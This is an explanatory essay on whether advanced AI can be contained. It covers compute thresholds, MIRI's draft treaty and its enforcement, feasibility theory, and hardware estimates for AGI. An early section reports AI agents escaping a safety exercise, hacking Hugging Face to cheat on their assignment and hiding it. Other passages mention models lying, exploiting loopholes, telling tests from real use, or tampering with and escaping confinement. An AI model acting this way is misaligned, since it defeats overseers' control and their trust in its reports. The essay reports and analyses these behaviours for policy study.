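# Can advanced AI be contained? Judging the feasibility of measures before and after it exists

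## What containment means before and after advanced AI exists

People can try to control dangerous artificial intelligence through prior restrictions or containment. Prior restrictions are limits on hardware, training or research that take effect before a dangerous system exists. Containment is any measure that limits what an existing AI system can reach or do, including shutting it down. In everyday speech, people use "containment" for both, which obscures a practical difference between them.

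Restrictions imposed before advanced AI exists act on people, factories and chips. Customs officers stop shipments, licensing offices turn down requests, and inspectors count the racks in data centres. Some people will try to evade these rules, but mostly with front companies and false paperwork, which officials have dealt with for decades. Containment acts on a system that may itself resist. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why this matters even for careful developers, who will want to test a powerful AI before they use it. But if the system is at or above human level, the test may itself be unsafe, because the system may have reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators into something dangerous.

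Something like this happened ten years later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack in which over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that pursue a task with little human oversight) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that it went against what their human supervisors had asked. Chips covered by an export rule, by contrast, do not act to get around it.

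### AGI, compute and the stages of building a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Legislators have not always distinguished the two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, counts as superintelligence any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition includes AGI and, on a loose reading of "broad range", arguably some models already on sale. The bill also counts any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

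Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it performs. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100, a common AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip running continuously would need about three thousand years for a run of that size. Developers instead use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The need for so many chips makes training a plausible target for inspectors. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. For example, the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation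 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the network, for instance by rewarding good answers. The finished model is stored as a file of these weights. Inference means running the finished model, such as when a person asks it to plan a trip and it produces an itinerary.

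### Where "before" ends

The line between before and after falls at the first trained system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Until then, the danger can only come from a future training run, so rules on training can be enough. Afterwards, a thief or a careless owner can copy the system's weights, and each copy runs on far fewer chips than the training needed, so rules must cover inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues draw the same line and warn that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. An inspector can more easily establish that a cluster is not training a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one.

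The second trigger they name is AI that can do a substantial part of AI research. Such a system might harm nobody directly, but it could speed up the discovery of more efficient algorithms. Reaching a given level of ability would then take less hardware, so limits on hardware would become less effective.

Neither trigger depends on the arrival of AGI. A system highly skilled at hacking or biology could cross the line while still failing at ordinary office work. The LessWrong post *Is it possible to prevent AGI* instead puts the boundary at the arrival of an *independent* AGI, and says prevention remains at least theoretically possible until then. That is true almost by definition, but this boundary comes too late to mark when rules on training stop being enough, because a system that does only what its owner wants can still do catastrophic harm if the owner is malicious.

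In late 2026 nobody outside the leading laboratories can say with much confidence how close AI is to AGI, and the people inside may not know either. One reason is that ability has grown unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes such ability as "jagged". At the start of the year leading systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but could still miscount the objects in a picture. They have improved a great deal since, and the best now outdo nearly everyone in mathematics. But they do not outdo people at everything, so there is unlikely to be a single day on which AI becomes AGI.

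Laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. One of the systems that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 was an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use. Developers can use such a model internally, most likely for AI research, which is the second trigger. The transition from before to after advanced AI could therefore happen inside one company some months before anyone else notices.

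A model's abilities can also grow after training, which is perhaps the worst problem for rules based on training FLOP. Developers have made large gains by letting models use more compute at inference to work through intermediate steps before answering. They also add software that helps models plan and use tools. A model that was within a safety limit when its training ended could therefore exceed it later, with no new training run for an inspector to find. Tests do not resolve this problem, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Governments must choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting for evidence that may arrive too late.

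The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems as of February lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. The Hugging Face attack does not refute this, since escaping a test is not in itself a loss of control, but it suggests that the judgement needs to be reassessed often.

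### The measures on offer

| Measure | What it acts on | When it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Factories, exports, data centres | Before | A halt to data-centre construction |
| Limits on training | Developers' large training runs | Before | A compute threshold |
| Limits on research | Researchers and their methods | Before | A ban on work toward more efficient training |
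| Confinement at the source | The AI's own computer environment | After | A sealed machine with no network connection |
| Hardening | Power grids, networks, weapons and their guards | After, if people build it before | Several people must approve any access |
| Emergency shutdown | The machines and networks that a loose AI uses | After | Switching off the internet |

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would restrict hardware before advanced AI exists by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI. Limits on training and limits on research are separate measures, but neither is enough alone, because models improve both when developers use more computing operations and when they find better algorithms.

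Confinement at the source, or boxing, keeps an AI inside an isolated computer environment. Hardening protects the outside world so that an AI that is loose can do less harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a good case that hardening covers far more threats than boxing. A hardened power grid protects against any AI, including one that a criminal or a rogue state has set loose on purpose, while a box protects only against the AI inside it, and only for as long as its owner wants it closed. The drawback of hardening is that so many things need protecting, from nuclear weapons to water supplies to self-driving cars.

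Emergency shutdown is for an AI that has already escaped containment. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools for this purpose. These extreme measures can help only if control is still recoverable. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. The table's entry for hardening is unusual because hardening helps after a dangerous system exists but has to be paid for beforehand.

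A government can choose more than one row. Sanders and Casar combine a ban, a pause in advanced development and export controls with a new federal agency. Among other duties, the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

### What "is it feasible?" asks

Much of the disagreement about containment comes from treating three questions as one: whether people can carry out a measure, whether it would prevent the harm if they carried it out as designed, and whether anyone would do it and keep doing it.

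The answers can differ for a single measure. It is easy to build a computer with no network connection, but that might not hold a superintelligence, since Stuxnet, malicious software written by people, got across such a gap. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will for it does not exist. Hardening may have problems on all three counts. The forum post raises doubts about whether society could protect so much equipment, whether the protection would hold against weapons based on new science, and whether anyone will try when few decision-makers believe in the danger.

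In *Political Feasibility*, the political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) proposed two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an outcome is infeasible if bringing it about would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The second compares outcomes by how probable they are if the agent tries to achieve them, given soft constraints such as the economy, existing institutions and culture. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, illustrates this with a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they go bad. A fruit-pickers' union will very probably manage it. One person working alone has a chance close to zero, yet a cautious observer might still not call the task strictly impossible, so the yes-or-no test can miss this important difference between them. A crowd with no means of coordinating is not an agent at all on her account,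 even if it has enough people to pick the grapes, and states without an agreement are in much the same position.

Few measures in the table break a hard constraint, so calling most of them "possible" is a weak recommendation. The yes-or-no test matters more for claims about the AI. Anyone who says a superintelligence couldn't be contained even in principle is asserting a hard constraint on people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, assert that the AI would face hard constraints too, since it would still have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They are correct, but this leaves open whether those limits are tight enough to protect anyone.

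A measure can become more or less feasible over time. Silva (2019) points out in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that people can overcome soft constraints, so an inspection regime that is unlikely to succeed this year may have a better chance after five years of preparation. Measures can also interfere with each other. Hamlin (2017) stresses in *Feasibility Four Ways* that several actions may each be feasible alone but not together. For example, a strict ban on AI research might block tools that defenders would want for hardening their networks.

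The three questions fit together as probabilities. Let T mean that a government or company adopts a measure and keeps it up, D that its staff carry it out as designed, and S that the harm is averted as a result. The chance of success by this route is

P(T) × P(D given T) × P(S given T and D).

As an illustration, suppose a treaty has a 10 percent chance of lasting adoption, a 90 percent chance of then being carried out faithfully, and an 80 percent chance of then preventing the harm. Its overall chance of success is about 7 percent. Suppose also that a laboratory is 90 percent likely to adopt a sealed test environment and 90 percent likely to build it properly, but that the environment would have only a 10 percent chance of holding a superintelligence. Its overall chance of success is about 8 percent. A person who hears only that both measures are "infeasible" doesn't learn that the treaty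 needs better diplomacy and the test environment needs better engineering.

The philosophers' scale leaves out the agent's own willingness, so for a single agent it drops P(T). Lawford-Smith does this deliberately, because a person's unwillingness to do something is no reason to stop demanding it of her. Other people's willingness does count, as a soft constraint. For Washington, therefore, Chinese reluctance makes a worldwide halt less feasible, but American reluctance does not make an American halt less feasible. Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that this misses a large class of ordinary judgements about the obstacles that keep people from trying in the first place. He is surely right about forecasting, since an estimate that assumed every government would try would overstate every treaty's chances. His objection is less help to a minister deciding whether to sign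 a treaty, because she can hardly offer her own unwillingness as proof that signing is infeasible.

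## The case for stopping dangerous AI before it is built

The most detailed plan for prior restriction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Four of its staff, Scher and colleagues, wrote the draft treaty mentioned above. They start from the premise that nobody can tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) before building superintelligence, because developers still fail at much easier tasks. For example, users can talk current models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their assignments.

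People can usually recover when a weak AI system fails, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. Proponents of this argument therefore want a halt rather than licences or safety standards, because a regulator cannot certify a method as safe when nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely.

A person can think that things will probably go well and still find the plan worthwhile. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents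 gave a lower figure, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to accept the plan.

A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world. The general idea has supporters well beyond MIRI. Scher and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

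### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. The Council would act only by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A technical body under the Council would run inspections and update the rules. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries would have a reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips, or own and operate them under supervision. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

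The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only training techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

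Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no government can stop people running these models, but would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

MIRI acknowledges that its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a guess. It would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can measure those before training, so it uses computation as a proxy. The limit is a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, and less than a hundredth of the largest runs that year. The gap is meant as a buffer, because better algorithms will make runs of the same size more dangerous over time. Other treaty advocates would allow much more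 computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in the main proposals and finds one ban that starts at 10^25 FLOP and two that start at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

Rules on training are only useful if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether kept together or networked, outside declared and monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely, for instance to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track every new AI chip from the factory to its destination. The Council could cap yearly production, because a country that left the treaty could build superintelligence sooner if chips had piled up during the halt.

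### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 chips and the limits on training fit together, and the arithmetic is short. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Sixteen of them could in theory perform 1.58 × 10^16 a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Then:

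- 10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore take under three weeks to reach the level at which runs require approval, but would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues assume, more favourably to a cheat, that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and achieve 50 percent of the maximum. The times then fall to about a week and two years, and Scher and colleagues call a two-year run only "somewhat impractical".

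The limit on further training of old models is even weaker. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months under the slower assumptions and in 73 days under the faster ones. In that time, a small group could download a strong model and retrain it past the legal limit without owning enough chips to be inspected. To enforce this rule, the treaty would depend much more on the law and on informers than on the chip count.

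Larger clusters are far quicker, as this table shows on the authors' faster assumptions.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
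| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The target dates in the last column are based on the times beside them. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, inspectors would aim to reach each size at about the time, or just before, its owner could finish a banned run begun on the day the treaty took effect. The treaty text is stricter, giving countries 120 days to bring in every cluster above the limit. The slower schedule is surely more realistic, because small clusters are hard to find.

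The limit is sixteen H100s, rather than a hundred or a thousand, because the table shows that 100 unmonitored chips could complete a banned run in four months. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, and two rival proposals would start licensing at speeds that correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. A much lower limit would start to affect ordinary people, whereas sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

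The table is also relevant to the objection that the plan is too lenient because it leaves the big data centres standing. A country that openly broke the treaty could use a centre with 100,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the legal limit, in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories instead. They decided against this because it would deprive everyone of existing AI services, but their choice would leave other countries very little time to respond to a violation.

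### Limits on research, and how the coalition would enforce them

A cap on computation doesn't limit improvements in algorithms and data. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects these improvements to keep advancing AI even if the cap is below the amount of computation developers commonly use today. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

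The plan proposes restrictions on research more reluctantly than its other measures. It calls them "normally a bad idea" but defends them as necessary because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. A single discovery can reduce it by more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

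Chip limits can't catch most of this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the number the draft would let anyone own without inspection. The coalition would have to monitor people instead. It could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher estimates that the relevant people number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and expects that penalties could include prison.

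Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would then fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls the number speculative, and no data support it. A decline is plausible because most researchers want a salary, colleagues and a clean record. But some research would remain, and the draft provides for regular tests of newly trained models so that the technical body can lower the thresholds if progress continues.

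In the mild first stage of enforcement, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. But because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

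After a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage an AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force, even in a country outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues spell out these powers because they think threats deter better when everyone knows about them in advance. The attacker must explain publicly what it is doing and why, stop when the danger has passed, and take no territory. The threat is believable against a small country, but carrying it out between the United States and China would mean one nuclear power bombing another, so their restraint would have to rest mostly on a shared fear of superintelligence.

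A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Few governments that wanted to leave would agree to that, and the paper concedes that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### The argument against waiting

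Many people who fear superintelligence would prefer to stop later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI equalled the top human experts in 2035, and start again in 2040. Stopping later would let people enjoy years of benefits that MIRI's plan gives up, and let safety researchers study much more capable systems or even use them in their work.

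Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to stop at a chosen point. Developers find out what a model can do after training it, sometimes long after. A government that stops too early loses some benefits that it can recover later, but one that stops too late may not get another chance.

Gan's model illustrates how little time governments could have to stop AI development at the right point. The model covers progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan assumes takes 18 months at full speed. Half of that progress happens in the last three months, because better models speed up research, and Gan assigns three quarters of the risk of catastrophe to those months. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. They give some support to waiting, since most of the danger comes late. But governments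 that planned to use the safer period in full would have to recognise its end within weeks, using tests that do not reliably measure danger.

Waiting also makes control more invasive, because once a dangerous model exists, rules must cover inference. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model trained in a large, inspected data centre could later run on a cluster well below the 16-chip limit. Governments would have to monitor machines of that size everywhere, and either look for forbidden uses or check that each machine ran only approved models.

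Meanwhile, chips are spreading. Scher and colleagues believed smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. They thought governments probably had not yet built large secret facilities, but would have more reason to as they came to see AI as a source of power.

Some developers hope that AI itself will solve alignment, in which case a short pause near the end would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies became much more careful. But they worry that an AI weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem quickly, and that one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. People would also need some way to trust its answers.

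These arguments make a good case for stopping before danger is visible, but they do not settle when to stop. Uncertainty about what the next model can do would have been a reason to stop in 2020 too. The proposed date relies on forecasts, and the cited experts' median estimates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A reader who doesn't expect this automation until 2060 could accept these arguments and still favor waiting.

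The draft lets people keep using existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, and Scher now expects that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, the coalition would need controls on inference from the first day, a burden that stopping early was supposed to avoid.

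### How governments could lose the choice

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, considers whether governments that do not want to stop AI now could still do so if they changed their minds in a few years. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. The paper lists fifteen developments that could make it much harder, or impossible, to prevent or control such models. They fall into four groups.

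Governments could lose track of hardware. Smuggled chips leave no sales records to trace, and a country that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Even an honest country would have to prove to its rivals that it has no chips hidden on its military bases. Production of advanced AI chips could also spread beyond the few factories that now make nearly all of them, though Barnett considers this less likely in the near term. And if owners learned to fool the monitoring equipment, governments might have to shut down the chips, which would make a halt far more expensive.

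Limits on training could also stop working even if the chips were still easy to track. Developers might learn to train a large model across many small, legal clusters, or find methods that need much less computation. The limits already don't cover gains from longer reasoning at inference. Restrictions on research are supposed to prevent such advances, but researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

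If someone builds a dangerous model, deleting it would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies of a model during training, spread over many chips, and save intermediate versions. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a company deleted every copy, a rival government could not verify this. Control would be harder still if the weights became public, or if the model could copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down.

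Finally, governments could lose the political ability to act. Businesses, armies and individuals may come to depend on AI and on its continued improvement. AI companies already lobby against regulation and will have more money to do so. Major powers could refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement almost unthinkable and give both sides a reason to build AI faster.

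Barnett also rates how easily governments could undo each development. Five are rated almost impossible to reverse: more efficient algorithms, new ways of building AI, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can sustain itself. All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy very easily. Of the four developments rated reversible, three are political: company influence, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement. A government that decides to act in 2030 may still be able to persuade a reluctant rival, but it cannot make researchers forget a training method. If Barnett's ratings are right, the need to act soon comes mainly from what laboratories could train and publish before governments intervene.

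Nobody knows exactly when it becomes too late to stop dangerous AI from being built, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model is good enough at research to start a runaway process. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. But they also cannot rule out that it is already too late, and this possibility becomes more serious as companies automate their research.

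Barnett recommends modest steps for now, none of which would halt AI development. Governments would record where AI chips are, keep chip-making in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. The argument for these steps is easier to accept than the one for the draft treaty, because it requires only a fair chance that governments will someday want to stop AI development. However, Barnett would also limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, which would make universities and small firms more dependent on a handful of suppliers.

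### What the plan would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a full halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating powers that a government could abuse.

The longer a halt lasts, the more useful AI is lost, and this one could last for decades. Under the proposal, it would end only after alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development would also have to be in place. These conditions are vague enough that one cautious member of the Council could prolong the halt indefinitely. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that states the conditions under which it would end altogether.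 Finke suggests a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when development could resume. That might reassure governments that fear giving up a technology forever, but developers who expected the halt to expire could spend the time preparing to race.

Secrets would leak because inspectors need to see so much. Before approving a medium-sized run, they would examine all its code and data, which might include medical records or a company's most valuable methods. The draft forbids them from taking data out of the building and requires a log of everything they open. It also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but those are where a rival would expect to find a secret project.

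The research limits raise the most serious worry about civil liberties. Scher lists 28 possible ways of enforcing them, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, searches of homes and files, lie detectors, and sting operations to catch people willing to join an illegal project. Scher warns that some of these may prove undesirable on closer inspection. But a government that adopted even half of them would have a permanent system for watching scientists, and the legal definition of forbidden research could change as technology developed. A ruler could plausibly use that system against critics who work with computers.

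Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is much worse for freedom. They write that if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. Narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries could limit abuse.

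The comparison is fair within limits, but it fits poorly with the rest of their case. Ten people could rule through a superintelligence only if it did what they wanted, and the authors think developers are not on track to achieve that, so by their reasoning continued development would more likely leave nobody ruling. The reply is stronger when applied to the AI that would come before superintelligence, which could already give a government or a company unusual power over everyone else. But a halt would only freeze the technology at its current level, leaving existing systems with the people who control them. One of the two governments with a veto over the safeguards would also be a one-party state that already monitors its citizens closely.

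## The case that limits on hardware and training will not hold

MIRI's plan relies on counting chips, because advanced chips are expensive and few factories can make them. Some people who fear AGI just as much doubt that dangerous AI will always need large numbers of them. If good enough software could run AGI on an ordinary computer, huge numbers of people would already have the hardware and lack only the software. A government would then have to stop anyone, anywhere, from inventing that software or passing it on.

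Knowledge is harder to restrict than hardware. Chip factories are large and depend on rare machines, and inspectors can confiscate chips, but a researcher can memorize a training method that takes up a few pages and carry it across a border. Cogliati, who has written several essays on hardware limits, guesses that a program to train and run a transformer would fit in 64 kilobytes, the entire memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982.

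How much this matters depends on how little hardware AGI could need, and on how quickly developers are approaching that minimum.

### How little hardware AGI might need

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, estimates a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer could run an AGI that thinks at human speed and is as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann was. The computer would have an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card from 2022.

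Byrnes treats the brain as an upper bound on the computing power needed. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation per signal, so a computer would need at most about 10^14 operations a second, and the graphics card can do 8.3 × 10^13. He thinks the real requirement is far lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same method directly for a chip. There would be no need to imitate every cell, which would be like multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator.

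Byrnes admits that he has no justification for the factor of 100. The estimate of one operation per signal is also at the bottom of the range in the report he builds on, which goes up to 100. He first thought an adult brain stored about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to as much as 100 in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. The graphics card holds only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes kept his odds anyway, and slower storage might hold the rest, since people use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

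Two commenters who work through the same problem reach much higher numbers. One points out that a graphics card can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them from memory. A model with as many connections as a brain would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 manages 10^12, so it would take a hundred cards. The other, an engineer who works on chips for running AI, calculates that storing the connections would take 68 terabytes, or about 960 data-centre chips costing perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replies that software doesn't need to store a brain's connections one by one. They disagree about whether an AGI would need something like all those connections, or whether the brain has so many only because its cells are slow and unreliable. Nobody can settle this without knowing much more about how brains learn.

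Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has suggested a far lower minimum. He would not be surprised if people eventually found a way to run AGI on a home computer from 1995. He gave no calculation, and he added that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand. His guess is therefore no guide to the next few decades, but it is relevant to whether a limit on chips could last forever.

Cogliati asks which computers are too weak to run a dangerous AGI. A Commodore 64 can't hold the 20,000 words of a typical adult vocabulary, let alone their meanings, and it can't simulate even a tiny block of matter. An AGI confined to one couldn't persuade people to help it or work out how to manipulate its surroundings. Cogliati also considers home computers of about 1985, such as the Atari 520ST, almost certainly safe. The method's weakness is that it identifies a safe level of computing power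 but not the level at which danger begins. Cogliati is confident that a machine 2.4 trillion times faster than a Commodore 64 could run a superintelligence, but is much less sure about anything in between. Many small machines could also work together over a network.

Estimates for brain emulation (copying a brain's activity in software) are higher still. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16, and Cogliati elsewhere uses 10^18 and a petabyte of storage. These figures are a reasonable ceiling if the copy needs no finer detail than the connections, but they are a poor guide to what AGI would need, since its designers would not have to copy a brain. In early 2023, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

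| Estimate | Machine | Operations a second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogliati's safe level | Home computer of about 1985 | 10^5 or less | Almost none |
| Yudkowsky's eventual minimum | Home computer of 1995 | Up to about 10^8 | Almost none |
| Byrnes | One gaming graphics card | 8.3 × 10^13 | About 0.1 |
| Reader's correction for memory speed | 100 gaming graphics cards | 8.3 × 10^15 | About 8 |
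| Kurzweil's brain figure | Small cluster | 2 × 10^16 | About 20 |
| Metaculus median | Medium cluster | 3 × 10^17 | About 300 |
| Cogliati's higher brain figure | Large cluster | 10^18 | About 1,000 |

The fastest machine in the table is about ten trillion times as fast as the slowest. A limit that was safe on every estimate would ban practically every computer and phone now in use. Cogliati would accept that, but it is hard to imagine a government that would. The estimates in the middle of the table matter more for policy, because MIRI's draft lets anyone own 16 H100-equivalents without inspection, and several of the estimates are near or below that. If those estimates are right, inspectors could not stop someone from running an AGI whose weights had leaked.

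The draft mainly restricts training, however, and all these estimates are about running a finished system. The same reasoning gives a rough figure for training if a child's upbringing counts as a training run. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain working at Byrnes's 10^14 operations a second would use

10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about a sixteenth of the amount the treaty would ban. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do that much computation in about four months, and the largest training runs of 2025 used more than a thousand times as much. One of Byrnes's critics makes a similar comparison for language alone, estimating perhaps 10^22 FLOP for the brain's language areas and 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

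The comparison suggests that much better training methods are possible, but not that anyone will find them soon. Evolution may have already built into a child's brain much of what it needs for learning, and nobody knows how to write a program that learns the way a child does.

### How fast the requirement is falling

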